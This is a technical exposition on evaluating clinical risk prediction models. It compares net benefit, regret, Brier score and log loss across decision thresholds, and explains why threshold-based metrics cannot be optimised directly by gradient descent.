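The reply by Flores and colleagues starts from regret, in which an unnecessary treatment costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c:

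regret(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

These two costs are the harm H and the benefit B, scaled to add up to 1. Since c = H/(B + H), the cost ratio c equals the decision threshold t, and FP and FN are the errors at that threshold.

Net benefit contains the same information. Every patient with the disease is either a true positive or a false negative, so TP/n = prevalence − FN/n. Substituting this into the formula for net benefit gives

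net benefit = prevalence − FN/n − (FP/n) × c/(1 − c)

net benefit = prevalence − regret(c)/(1 − c)

For the sensitive test at a threshold of 5%, regret is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295. Net benefit is therefore 0.20 − 0.0295/0.95 = 0.169, as in the table. Prevalence and 1 − c are the same for all models at a given threshold, so the model with the lowest regret always has the highest net benefit.

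### From regret to the two losses

Now suppose that nobody knows the threshold. Take one patient with a predicted risk of p, and let c run through every value from 0 to 1. If the patient has the disease, the doctor misses it whenever c is above p, at a cost of 1 − c. If the patient does not have the disease, the doctor treats unnecessarily whenever c is at or below p, at a cost of c. To add up these costs, one has to decide how much weight w(c) each threshold gets:

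patient with the disease: ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from p to 1

patient without the disease: ∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to p

The simplest choice is equal weight, w(c) = 1. The integrals are then (1 − p)²/2 and p²/2, which are half the squared differences between predicted risk and outcome. Averaging over patients gives

Brier score = 2 × average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1

For log loss, the weight is w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). In the integral for a patient with the disease, 1 − c cancels and leaves ∫ 1/c dc from p to 1, which is −ln p. For a patient without the disease, c cancels and leaves ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from 0 to p, which is −ln(1 − p). In both cases this is the patient's log loss, so averaging over patients gives

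log loss = ∫ regret(c)/(c(1 − c)) dc, for c from 0 to 1

The Brier score is twice the regret averaged over all thresholds. Flores and colleagues omit this factor of two from their theorem, although it appears in their proof. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) includes it. The two lymph node tests confirm the factor, with regrets of 0.01 + 0.39c for the sensitive test and 0.10 − 0.06c for the specific test. Averaged over all thresholds, these are 0.205 and 0.07, exactly half the Brier scores of 0.41 and 0.14. The factor does not affect how models rank, but it matters when interpreting a Brier score as an average regret.

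These results predate the medical dispute. Flores and colleagues trace them to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and credit the statistician Mark Schervish with recognising in 1989 that the integral runs over decisions with different cost ratios. Zhu and colleagues use the general result that every proper loss that is zero for a perfect prediction is a weighted integral of regret across thresholds. A developer who chooses such a loss is therefore choosing how much each threshold matters, even without thinking about thresholds. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the regret at that threshold, which ranks models in the same order as net benefit.

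### What the weights imply

Both losses therefore measure decisions, but for someone whose threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This explains the result for the lymph node tests, whose regret lines cross at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that threshold and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score gives 80% of its weight to thresholds above 20%, which no surgeon in the example would use. For a prostate biopsy, reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20%, so they receive only 15% of the weight.

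Log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 21 at 5%, and about 101 at 1%. Thresholds between 1% and 10% get slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%, whereas in the Brier score they get less than a quarter as much. Log loss is therefore more sensitive to errors at low risks. Predicting 5% for the patient whose risk is 15% raises the expected log loss by 0.070, while predicting 50% for the patient whose risk is 60% raises it by 0.020.

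Log loss gives more weight than the Brier score to the low thresholds that are common in medicine, but it weights thresholds near 100% just as heavily. It also depends strongly on thresholds so low that doctors would treat almost everyone. If the predicted risk for a patient with the disease falls from 1% to 0.01%, the log loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998. This change would affect treatment only if the doctor's threshold were between 0.01% and 1%. Flores and colleagues suggest that such sensitivity may be desirable when one type of error is disproportionately harmful, but it is of little use to a urologist deciding on a biopsy.

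### Averaging over plausible thresholds

A decision curve shows each threshold separately, so readers can ignore irrelevant thresholds, but it does not show which model is better overall when two curves cross. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that decision curve analysts have avoided measuring the area under the curve, which would give a single number.

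Flores and colleagues propose a middle course, the bounded Brier score, which averages regret only over a plausible range from a to b. An analyst can calculate it from two ordinary Brier scores. The analyst first clips the predicted risks, which means raising any risk below a to a and lowering any risk above b to b. Doing the same to the outcomes turns every 0 into a and every 1 into b. Then, with the factor of two included,

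average regret from a to b = (Brier score of clipped risks − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2(b − a))

where both Brier scores use the original outcomes for comparison. For the lymph node example, a range of 5% to 20% changes the ranking:

| Strategy | Average regret, all thresholds | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.070 | 0.093 |
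| Treat everyone | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.100 | 0.175 |

The sensitive test is now clearly the best. Treating everyone scores slightly worse than the specific test, despite having a much higher net benefit at 5%, because it is better than the specific test only at thresholds below about 12%. Flores and colleagues repeated the whole comparison on simulated data and found that bounded scores ranked the options in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. Their results for the tests and default strategies agree with the table above, but their results for the prediction models are less trustworthy because the supposedly well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates risk.

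They also give an example with real patients. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but experts put the risk threshold for offering it at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models with two XGBoost models, one of which they had modified to use an internal decision threshold of 2%. Across all thresholds, the modified model was the worst of the four, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a bounded Brier score about 18% lower. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score or log loss would have rejected the model with the lowest regret at the thresholds doctors use.

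A range with sharp ends treats a threshold of 5% as fully plausible and one of 4.9% as impossible. The weighted Brier score of Zhu and colleagues instead uses a smooth curve of weights, normally a beta distribution, which can be broad or narrow and peak at any threshold. Two of their examples peak at 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The narrower one suits patients with similar preferences, and the broader one suits a more varied group or a less certain analyst. Researchers could find the weights by showing doctors a series of patients with their predicted risks and asking whom they would treat.

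In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues compared two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUROC and Brier score. At a threshold of 30%, the first model had a net benefit of 0.327 and the second 0.384. A weighted Brier score that emphasised low thresholds also favoured the second model, at 0.073 against 0.096 (lower is better). The researchers then distorted the second model by pushing its predicted risks away from 30% in both directions. Net benefit at 30% did not change, because every patient stayed on the same side of the threshold, but the weighted Brier score got slightly worse. This sensitivity to the distortion is an advantage if doctors will also use the predicted risks to counsel patients.

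Flores and colleagues object that clinicians can name the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds but can't easily say how spread out a beta distribution should be. But the exact shape may not matter much. Zhu and colleagues found, using data from men with prostate cancer under surveillance, that their broad and narrow weights ranked the models in the same order, while equal weights gave a different order.

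### Whether gaps at different thresholds are comparable

Any average over thresholds assumes that a gap between two models at one threshold can be added to a gap at another. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, show why this is doubtful for the plain area under a decision curve. They imagine two groups of equal size who might be given a drug. In one group, the threshold is 10% and the drug does little good or harm. In the other, the patients are frail, the threshold is 11%, and the decision is a matter of life and death. A simple average of net benefit at the two thresholds counts both groups equally, although the decision matters far more for the frail patients. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so averaging it assumes that a true positive is worth the same to everyone.

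Their continuous net benefit corrects for this by restoring the actual size of the benefit B and the harm H at each threshold:

continuous net benefit = ∫ ω(t) × [(TP/n)/t − (FP/n)/(1 − t)] dt, where ω(t) = BH/(B + H)

With this weight, the expression inside the integral reduces to B × TP/n − H × FP/n, which is the gain in utility before dividing by B. The smaller of B and H largely determines ω. For preventive heart drugs, the smaller is usually the harm, H, so thresholds at which side effects are more serious get more weight.

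Log loss and the Brier score are special cases here too. If ω is the same at every threshold, the difference between two models is their difference in log loss, with the sign reversed. If ω = t(1 − t), it is half their difference in the Brier score, again with the sign reversed. Log loss therefore weights thresholds equally on this scale, and the Brier score weights them equally on the scale of regret. Neither weighting is neutral, because each implies something about how B + H varies with the threshold. Equal weights on regret imply that B + H is the same at every threshold, while a constant ω implies that it is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1% as at 50%.

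Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the metric on four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease, using data from the Framingham Heart Study. For decisions about lifestyle advice, they gave increasing weight to thresholds from 5% to 10%, after discussion with a clinician. The full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, a yes-or-no version of it scored 8.2, and a smaller model and a simple checklist of risk markers both scored 7.3. The plain area under the decision curve ranked them in the same order, so the correction made little practical difference here, partly because the ranking was much the same at every relevant threshold. The researchers recommend the metric as a supplement to decision curves.

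*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with Brier curves, which plot twice the regret against the threshold. The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score. The two kinds of curve always agree on which model is best at a given threshold, as the formula linking net benefit and regret implies. A gap of 0.01 between two decision curves is worth 10 true positives per 1,000 patients at any threshold, but the value of the same gap between two Brier curves depends on the threshold. It is worth 100 false positives per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 5% and 25 at 20%.

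Whether such gaps can be compared or added depends on why the thresholds differ. Decision curves hold the benefit B constant, so only the harm of unnecessary treatment, H, varies. Brier curves hold B + H constant. If a treatment places the same burden on every patient, H is that burden and B is the treatment's efficacy minus the burden, so B + H is the efficacy. Flores and colleagues consider a constant B + H the more natural assumption for prostate cancer screening, because patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are.

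Millard and colleagues show that both assumptions often fail. Lifestyle advice combined with statins prevents more heart disease than lifestyle advice alone, so B + H cannot be the same for both decisions. For osteoporosis, teriparatide is more effective than bisphosphonates but also more expensive, and B is the same for both only if the extra efficacy and the extra cost cancel out. They conclude that, in general, neither net benefit nor Brier loss can be added across thresholds, and that analysts should derive the weights from the clinical situation.

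The size of the effect depends on whether the harm or the benefit varies between thresholds. If the benefit is constant and the harm varies, gaps in regret are divided by 1 − c to give gaps in net benefit, which raises the weight of a 20% threshold by only 19% relative to a 5% threshold. If the harm is constant and the benefit varies, the correct divisor is c, which raises the weight of the 5% threshold fourfold relative to the 20% threshold, enough to change which model scores better when the curves cross.

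### How much is known about the threshold

The dispute is mainly about how much the developer knows about the threshold when choosing the model. If the threshold is known, net benefit at that threshold is the right metric, and performance at other thresholds is irrelevant. If only a range is known, a bounded or weighted average over thresholds suits the decision better. The ordinary Brier score and log loss are appropriate when the threshold could be almost anything, such as when a developer publishes a model for many different uses.

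Assel and colleagues argue that net benefit requires little extra information, since a doctor cannot act on a predicted risk without some view of how bad each error is. Flores and colleagues reply that the threshold may be definite when a doctor uses the model but still uncertain when the developer selects the model. Both can be right, because they are describing different moments. But complete ignorance of the threshold is rare in medicine. Clinicians could give a range for both ovarian tumour surgery and prostate biopsy, so averaging over all thresholds discards information the developer could have got by asking them.

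Using a narrow range of thresholds is also risky, because the score does not measure performance outside that range. The breast cancer model that was best between 1.66% and 3% had sharply rising regret at higher thresholds. A clinic that used it for a more burdensome treatment, with a much higher threshold, would make worse decisions than with any of the three models that scored worse in the narrow range.

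## Why threshold and rank metrics give gradient descent nothing to follow

Even when the decision threshold is known, gradient descent cannot train a model on net benefit at that threshold, because a slight change in a coefficient almost never changes net benefit.

Gradient descent changes each coefficient by the slope of the training loss times a chosen step size, in the direction that lowers the loss. (To maximise a metric such as net benefit, the software minimises its negative.) To find the slope, the software multiplies how fast the loss changes with each patient's predicted risk by how fast that risk changes with the coefficient, then adds the products across patients. In a logistic regression or a neural network, predicted risks change smoothly with the coefficients. But if small changes in the predicted risks leave the loss unchanged, the slope is zero and the coefficient stays where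 it is, however bad the resulting decisions are.

### Four patients at a threshold of 10%

Suppose a dataset contains only four patients:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Has the disease | Treated at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | No | No |
| B | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

There is one true positive and one false positive, so net benefit is 1/4 − (1/4) × (1/9) = 0.222. The model's worst mistake is patient B, who is ill but falls just short of the threshold. This is what happens as B's predicted risk goes up and the others stay the same:

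| B's predicted risk | B's log loss | Net benefit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.222 | 0.75 |
| 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.222 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.472 | 0.75 |
| 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.472 | 1.00 |

Raising B's predicted risk from 0.08 to 0.09 improves the prediction and lowers log loss, but net benefit does not change. Net benefit jumps at 0.10, when the doctor starts treating B, and then stays the same however high B's predicted risk goes. The AUROC jumps only when B's predicted risk passes that of C, who is healthy.

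Suppose the model's only adjustable coefficient is a constant added to everyone's log-odds. For log loss, the slope is the average of predicted risk minus outcome, which is −0.36. With a step size of 1, gradient descent adds 0.36 to the log-odds, which raises B's predicted risk from 8% to 11%, so B gets treated. For net benefit, the slope is 0, so gradient descent leaves the constant unchanged.

Log loss gives gradient descent a direction, but not always towards the highest net benefit. If training continues, gradient descent stops when the average predicted risk is 50%, because half of the patients are ill. All four patients are then above the threshold, and net benefit is 0.444, down from 0.472 earlier in training. An example with four patients is not evidence about real models, but it shows why a developer might want to train on net benefit.

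### Kinks and steps

Researchers often call metrics like these "non-differentiable", but the term also applies to some losses that work well with gradient descent, such as the hinge loss used to train support vector machines. For a patient with the disease, the hinge loss is 1 minus the model's score if the score is below 1, and zero otherwise. Its slope is −1 for scores below 1 and 0 for scores above 1, and is undefined only at exactly 1. Patients rarely score exactly 1, and if one does, the software can use the slope from either side. For every patient with the disease who scores below 1, the slope still pushes the score up.

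Net benefit has steps instead of kinks. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) illustrates the difference by blurring a function, which means adding random noise to its input and averaging the results. Suppose a function is flat up to zero and then rises with a slope of 1. At the kink, half of the noisy inputs land where the slope is 0 and half where it is 1, so the average slope is 0.5, which is the correct slope of the blurred curve. If the function instead jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, every noisy input lands on a flat part, so the average slope is 0. But the blurred curve has a slope of about 0.4 at the jump if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average slope leaves out this rise because the original function rises only at a single point.

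Every metric that depends on which patients are above a threshold has this problem. Tsoi, Candon and colleagues (2020), in *An End-to-End Approach for Training Neural Network Binary Classifiers*, trace it to the function that turns a predicted risk into a yes or a no. The slope of that function is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, make the same point about accuracy, F scores and the average of sensitivity and specificity.

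Metrics based on ranks also change in steps, because the order of the patients changes only when one patient's prediction passes another's. *Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) plots the error rate, F1, the AUROC and two other metrics for a batch of ten predictions as two of the predictions vary. The plots show flat regions separated by sudden jumps. One remedy is to replace each jump with a steep but smooth slope, as in smooth net benefit.

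### Metrics that do not add up over patients

Smoothing does not solve a separate problem that arises when developers train on a few patients at a time. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so developers of neural networks usually compute it on a small random batch, take a step, and draw another batch. This works well if the loss is an average over patients, because the batch gradient then equals the full-dataset gradient on average.

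Net benefit is such an average. As Gorgels and colleagues show, each treated patient with the disease contributes 1, each treated patient without it contributes −t/(1 − t), and untreated patients contribute 0. F1 is not an average over patients. Its denominator includes the number of patients treated, so the value of finding one more patient with the disease depends on the decisions about everyone else. The difference appears when the four patients are split into two batches:

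| | A and B | C and D | Average of the batches | All four patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Over all six possible batches of two, the average F1 is 0.39, which is still too low. A smoothed F1 is also a ratio, so small batches distort it in the same way. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge this bias but found that large batches (1,024 cases for tabular data and 128 for images) were representative enough in practice. They also say that no metric based on true and false positives can be calculated patient by patient, but accuracy and net benefit can, because both are simple averages.

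Sensitivity at a fixed specificity, such as 90%, is even harder to estimate from a batch. The threshold must leave 90% of healthy patients below it, so it depends on how the model ranks all of them. In a batch with ten healthy patients, the threshold lies between their two highest scores, and a change in either score can alter the result for every patient with the disease.

The AUROC is an average over pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. A batch containing only A and C, or only B and D, has no such pair and therefore no AUROC. If 5% of patients have the disease, about one in five random batches of 32 contains nobody who has it. Batches that contain both kinds of patient give the right AUROC on average, so their estimates are noisy but, unlike those of F1, unbiased.

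*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) divides this noise into three parts, which shrink in proportion to the number of patients in the batch with the disease, the number without it, and the product of the two, respectively. With 2 ill and 62 healthy patients, these parts scale as 1/2, 1/62 and 1/124. Adding healthy patients therefore hardly helps, and for a rare disease the batch must be large enough to include several patients who have it.

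Researchers have found ways to train on some of these metrics with small batches. The methods in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (2015) can update a model after each data point, even for F1. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016) rewrites F1 so that bounds on the numbers of true and false positives give a lower bound on F1, which the software can raise by following its gradient. According to *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025), early methods for the AUROC needed the whole dataset at every step, but later ones rewrite the objective so that the software can process patients one at a time.

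### The slope in a large population

Net benefit is flat between jumps only because a dataset has a limited number of patients. In a very large population, some patients always have a predicted risk just below the threshold, so even a tiny rise in predicted risks changes some decisions, and expected net benefit changes smoothly.

Suppose that 400 people in a population of 100,000 have a predicted risk between 9.9% and 10%, and that their true risk is 14%. If the developer raises all predicted risks by 0.1 percentage points, doctors will treat these 400 people as well. Of these, 56 have the disease and 344 do not, so the gain is 56 − 344/9, or about 18 true positives. In general, when all predicted risks rise together,

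slope of expected net benefit = density of patients at the threshold × (their true risk − t)/(1 − t)

The density is the share of patients per unit of predicted risk. The slope is positive if the model underestimates the risk of patients at the threshold, negative if it overestimates their risk, and zero if their true risk equals t. Patients with predicted risks of 2% or 60% do not affect the slope.

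Few patients in a real dataset therefore help to estimate this slope. In a sample of 1,000 from the same population, about 40 would fall in a band one percentage point wide next to the threshold. If their true risk is 14%, between five and six of them should have the disease, and if it is 10%, four should. Chance typically shifts the number by about two, so the developer could not tell whether to raise or lower the predictions. Log loss uses the prediction errors for all 1,000 patients, which makes the fit more stable but relies on the model's form to carry information from patients far from the threshold to those near it.

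Econometricians have studied the same problem since 1975, when Charles Manski introduced the maximum score method. The method fits a linear rule, which adds up weighted predictors and classifies a case as positive if the total is above a cut-off. It chooses the weights that classify the largest share of cases correctly, which is equivalent to maximising net benefit at a threshold of 50%. The econometrician Joel Horowitz told Lee (2024), in *The ET Interview*, that the method effectively uses only observations extremely close to the point where the classification switches.

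Maximum score estimates improve slowly as patients are added. With standard methods, the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for maximum score the error shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. To speed this up, Horowitz replaced the jump with a smooth rise that gets steeper as the sample grows. Patients in a band around the cut-off then contribute to the estimate, and if the data are smooth enough, the error shrinks almost as fast as with standard methods.

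Cheng and Yang (2024) proved in *Inference for Optimal Linear Treatment Regimes in Personalized Decision-making* that the cube-root rate also applies to linear rules for choosing treatments. Only patients at the boundary between treatment and no treatment determine how sharply the expected outcome falls as the weights move away from their best values. Because estimates improve so slowly as data are added, Cheng and Yang concentrated on large samples, with 20,000 simulated patients and 9,697 from an intensive care database.

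The slow rate affects the weights more than the decisions. Cheng and Yang also showed that the estimated average outcome under the learned rule converges at the usual square-root rate. The expected outcome is nearly flat around the best rule, so a small error in the weights worsens it only in proportion to the square of the error. With eight times as many patients, the error in the weights halves and the resulting loss in expected outcome falls to a quarter. The slow rate is therefore a reason to expect unstable weights, but not necessarily bad decisions in a large dataset.

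Averaging over a continuous range of thresholds can also create a slope, even with few patients. The bounded Brier score, for example, averages regret over a range such as 5% to 20%. When a predicted risk inside the range rises slightly, it passes a few more thresholds, so the average changes smoothly. The score is flat outside the range, so only B and C of the four patients would influence the fit.

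### Searching without a gradient

Could a computer simply search for the coefficients with the highest net benefit? For the four patients, with one constant added to everyone's log-odds, this is easy. As the constant rises, D passes the threshold first, followed by C, B and A:

| Patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | 0.250 |
| C and D | 0.222 |
| B, C and D | 0.472 |
| All four | 0.444 |

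Even with only five possibilities to check, a search that makes small changes and accepts only improvements can get stuck. If it starts with D alone above the threshold, it would have to accept a fall to 0.222 before it could reach 0.472. The log loss of a logistic regression is convex (bowl-shaped), so it has no false low points where gradient descent could get stuck.

The number of ways a linear rule can divide patients into treated and untreated grows quickly with the number of patients and predictors. With 1,000 patients and eight predictors, there are up to about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, so checking them all is impractical. Evolutionary methods need no gradient because they repeatedly vary the candidate rules and keep the best, but Grabocka and colleagues dismiss them as too slow for this kind of training.

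No fast method is likely to find the most accurate linear rule for every dataset. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) considered data with only yes-or-no predictors and simple rules such as "fever and low platelets and no vaccination". They proved that even if such a rule correctly classifies 99% of patients, finding a linear rule that is right for 51% is NP-hard. A method that always did so quickly could also quickly solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone is already right for at least 50% of patients. The first such proof showed only that it is hard to guarantee coming within a factor of 261/262 of the best possible accuracy.

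Accuracy ranks rules in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 50%, so a fast method that maximised net benefit for any dataset and threshold would also solve this problem. But the proof applies only to methods that must return a linear rule. For methods that may return any kind of classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that researchers have shown hardness only under further assumptions, such as that certain problems about random logical formulas are hard.

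These are also worst-case results, based on artificial datasets with very many predictors. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for learning linear rules when the wrong labels occur at random. A hospital with a few thousand patients and a handful of predictors may be able to find the best rule exactly, for instance by integer programming. Unless those intractable problems turn out to be easy, the proofs rule out only a fast method guaranteed to work on all datasets.

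Developers therefore usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the metric they care about. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) sets out when this works for the error rate. Minimising a convex surrogate also minimises the error rate if the model can take any form and the surrogate slopes downward at a score of zero. Log loss and hinge loss both qualify.

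A model with a fixed form needs stronger conditions. Liu and colleagues showed that minimising a smooth surrogate, such as log loss, gives the same linear rule as maximum score if the best possible rule is linear and the predictors have a suitable joint distribution. Otherwise, minimising the surrogate may give a different rule that makes more mistakes.

### Why gradient boosting is affected too

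Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds a model from many small decision trees. Each new tree sorts the patients into groups, called leaves, and adds a correction to the log-odds of everyone in a leaf:

correction = −(sum of slopes) / (sum of second derivatives + penalty)

Each slope here is the rate at which a patient's loss changes with their log-odds. The second derivative is the rate at which that slope changes, and it determines how large a correction is sensible.

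For log loss, a patient's slope is the predicted risk minus the outcome, and the second derivative is risk × (1 − risk), which is always positive. If a leaf contains B and D, their slopes sum to −1.62 and their second derivatives to 0.28. With a penalty of 1, the correction is 1.62/(0.28 + 1) = 1.26. Developers normally apply only part of the correction. Applying 30% adds 0.38 to the log-odds and raises B's risk to 11%. With net benefit, both sums are zero, so the correction is zero. XGBoost also uses these sums to choose how to divide patients into leaves, so net benefit gives it no basis for choosing one division over another.

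Smoothing makes the slopes non-zero but can make the second derivatives negative, because an S-shaped curve reverses its bend at the threshold. For patients with the disease, the second derivative is negative below the threshold, where their risks most need to go up. With the middle of the three steepness settings that Gorgels and colleagues used, B's slope is −0.79 and the second derivative is −1.44. If B were alone in a leaf, the formula would give a correction of −1.79, which would lower B's risk.

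Gorgels and colleagues therefore tested two substitutes alongside the exact second derivative: an approximation that is never negative, and a constant 0.25 for every patient. For B alone, these would give corrections of +0.19 and +0.63, both in the right direction. The exact version does not always fail, because in a larger leaf, patients with positive second derivatives can outweigh those like B.

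### One diagnosis from many images

In medical imaging, a model often scores small parts of a sample, such as patches of a tissue slide or frames of a video, but the doctor needs one answer for the patient. Delahunt and colleagues point out that developers therefore need a rule to combine the scores, and that this rule is usually non-linear. Their own study of blood videos is one example.

In malaria diagnosis, such a rule can add a second set of steps. The software labels each suspicious object in a blood sample as a parasite or not, then calls the patient positive if the number of labelled parasites reaches a cut-off. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (2022) sets the cut-off at the average number of false detections in uninfected samples plus 1.65 standard deviations, to target a specificity of 95%. If the average is 6 and the standard deviation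 is 4, the cut-off is 12.6, so a patient needs 13 labelled parasites to test positive.

A better score for one parasite changes the diagnosis only if it changes that object's label and the patient previously had exactly 12 objects labelled as parasites. The cut-off also depends on all the uninfected samples together, so one patient's result can't be calculated separately from the others.

Gradient descent can work with some rules, such as using the highest patch score as the patient's score, because the result has kinks but no jumps. However, only the highest-scoring patch influences each step. Comparing the patient's score with a threshold introduces jumps again.

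Developers often avoid the problem by training on individual objects. Delahunt and colleagues note that object-level losses are also much smoother when objects outnumber patients. With 100 patients and 500 patches each, the patch error rate changes in steps of 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the patient error rate.

Classifying individual cells accurately does not guarantee accurate diagnoses. Malaria microscopy has to detect infections with as few as one parasite per 50,000 red blood cells. At that density, a model that mistakes only one healthy cell in 10,000 for a parasite would produce five false detections for every real parasite.

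### Common clinical metrics compared

The table shows which metrics have a usable gradient in a finite dataset, and which are averages over patients and therefore suit training in small batches. A metric with a usable gradient can still be a poor training loss. For example, the ratio of observed to expected cases has a gradient, but a model can achieve a perfect ratio by giving every patient the average risk.

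| Metric | Usable gradient | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded Brier score | Yes, for predicted risks inside the range | Yes |
| Observed / expected cases | Yes | No, a ratio of totals |
| Accuracy | No | Yes |
| Net benefit or regret at one threshold | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity at one threshold | No | Yes, over patients with the disease |
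| Specificity at one threshold | No | Yes, over patients without the disease |
| Positive predictive value | No | No, the denominator depends on who is treated |
| F1 score | No | No, the denominator depends on who is treated |
| AUROC | No | No, an average over pairs |
| Partial AUROC | No | No, depends on ranks across the dataset |
| AUPRC | No | No, depends on ranks across the dataset |
| Sensitivity at a fixed specificity | No | No, the threshold depends on all healthy patients |

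## The case for fitting by likelihood and applying the threshold afterwards

If gradient descent cannot optimise net benefit, a developer can leave it out of the fitting. The developer minimises log loss, checks that the predicted risks match observed frequencies, corrects them if they do not, and only then applies the decision threshold. Statisticians call the first step maximum likelihood because the parameters with the lowest log loss are those that make the observed outcomes most probable.

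### One model for every threshold

Treating a patient whose true risk is p adds, on average, p true positives and 1 − p false positives. The expected contribution to net benefit is therefore

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. Treating everyone above t collects all the positive contributions and none of the negative ones, so no other rule based on the same predictors has a higher expected net benefit. The argument works for any t, so one set of correct risks gives the best decisions at every threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients in three groups, with true risks of 4%, 15% and 60%, only the cut-off has to change:

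| Threshold | Groups treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | All three | 0.168 |
| 10% | Middle and high | 0.128 |
| 20% | High | 0.100 |

A developer who trained only on net benefit at a 10% threshold might get a model that predicts 11% for both the middle and the high group. At that threshold, the model has the same net benefit as the true risks, but at 20%, doctors who followed it would treat no one, so its net benefit would be zero.

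Doctors often use one prediction for several decisions. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, give the example of a cardiovascular risk estimate that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug and whether to perform a more dangerous procedure. If a safer drug becomes available, or a patient is unusually afraid of side effects, the doctor can change the threshold without changing the model.

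Flores and colleagues prove that t is the best cut-off for any calibrated model, so the predicted risks need not be exactly right for each patient. If 12% of the patients with a predicted risk of 12% have the disease, treating them is worthwhile at a threshold of 10%, even if some have a true risk of 5% and others 20%. But a calibrated model can still be useless. A model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated, but doctors who follow it will treat either everyone or no one.

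### What surrogate consistency guarantees

Used this way, log loss is a surrogate for net benefit. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with enough data, also leads to the best value of the real target. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, set out the general theory. It requires a link, which is a rule for turning the model's output into a decision. Here the link is "treat if the predicted risk is at least t". The surrogate is consistent if, for every true risk, all outputs that lead to a wrong decision have an expected loss at least some fixed amount above the minimum. (The literature calls this condition calibration, but it has nothing to do with agreement between predicted and observed risks.)

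The fixed amount is necessary because software only gets close to the minimum. With the hinge loss, the expected loss for a patient whose risk is above 50% is lowest at a score of exactly 1. If doctors treated only at scores of 1 or more, a score of 0.999 would have almost the lowest possible loss and still lead to the wrong decision. Moving the cut-off to 0 solves the problem.

Log loss meets the condition at every threshold. If the true risk is p and the predicted risk is q, the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by

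p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This excess is zero only when q = p, and it grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Any prediction on the wrong side of the threshold t therefore has an excess at least as large as a prediction of t itself. For a patient with a true risk of 15% and a threshold of 10%, that minimum is 0.012. The ordinary hinge loss meets the condition only when the threshold is 50%. The score that minimises its expected value is −1 for every patient whose risk is below 50%, so patients at 5% and 30% get the same score.

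The guarantee for log loss holds under these conditions:

- The training patients are a random sample from the population in which doctors will use the model.
- The type of model can represent the true risk as a function of the predictors, or can come as close to it as desired as the dataset grows.
- The dataset is large enough, relative to the model's flexibility, that the model does not fit chance patterns, and the software finds parameters close to the lowest log loss.
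- Doctors apply t to the predicted risk, and treating one patient does not prevent the treatment of another.

Net benefit then approaches the best achievable value at every threshold. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how far it can fall short in the meantime:

shortfall in net benefit ≤ √(excess log loss / 2) / (1 − t)

The excess is measured against the true risks and averaged over patients. If it is 0.0002, the shortfall at a threshold of 10% is at most 0.011. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX had an advantage of 0.014 over operating on everyone. To guarantee a shortfall smaller than that, the excess would have to be about 0.0003 or less, and few clinical datasets are large enough to ensure such a small excess. The actual shortfall is usually much smaller than the limit, because most errors do not move a patient across the threshold.

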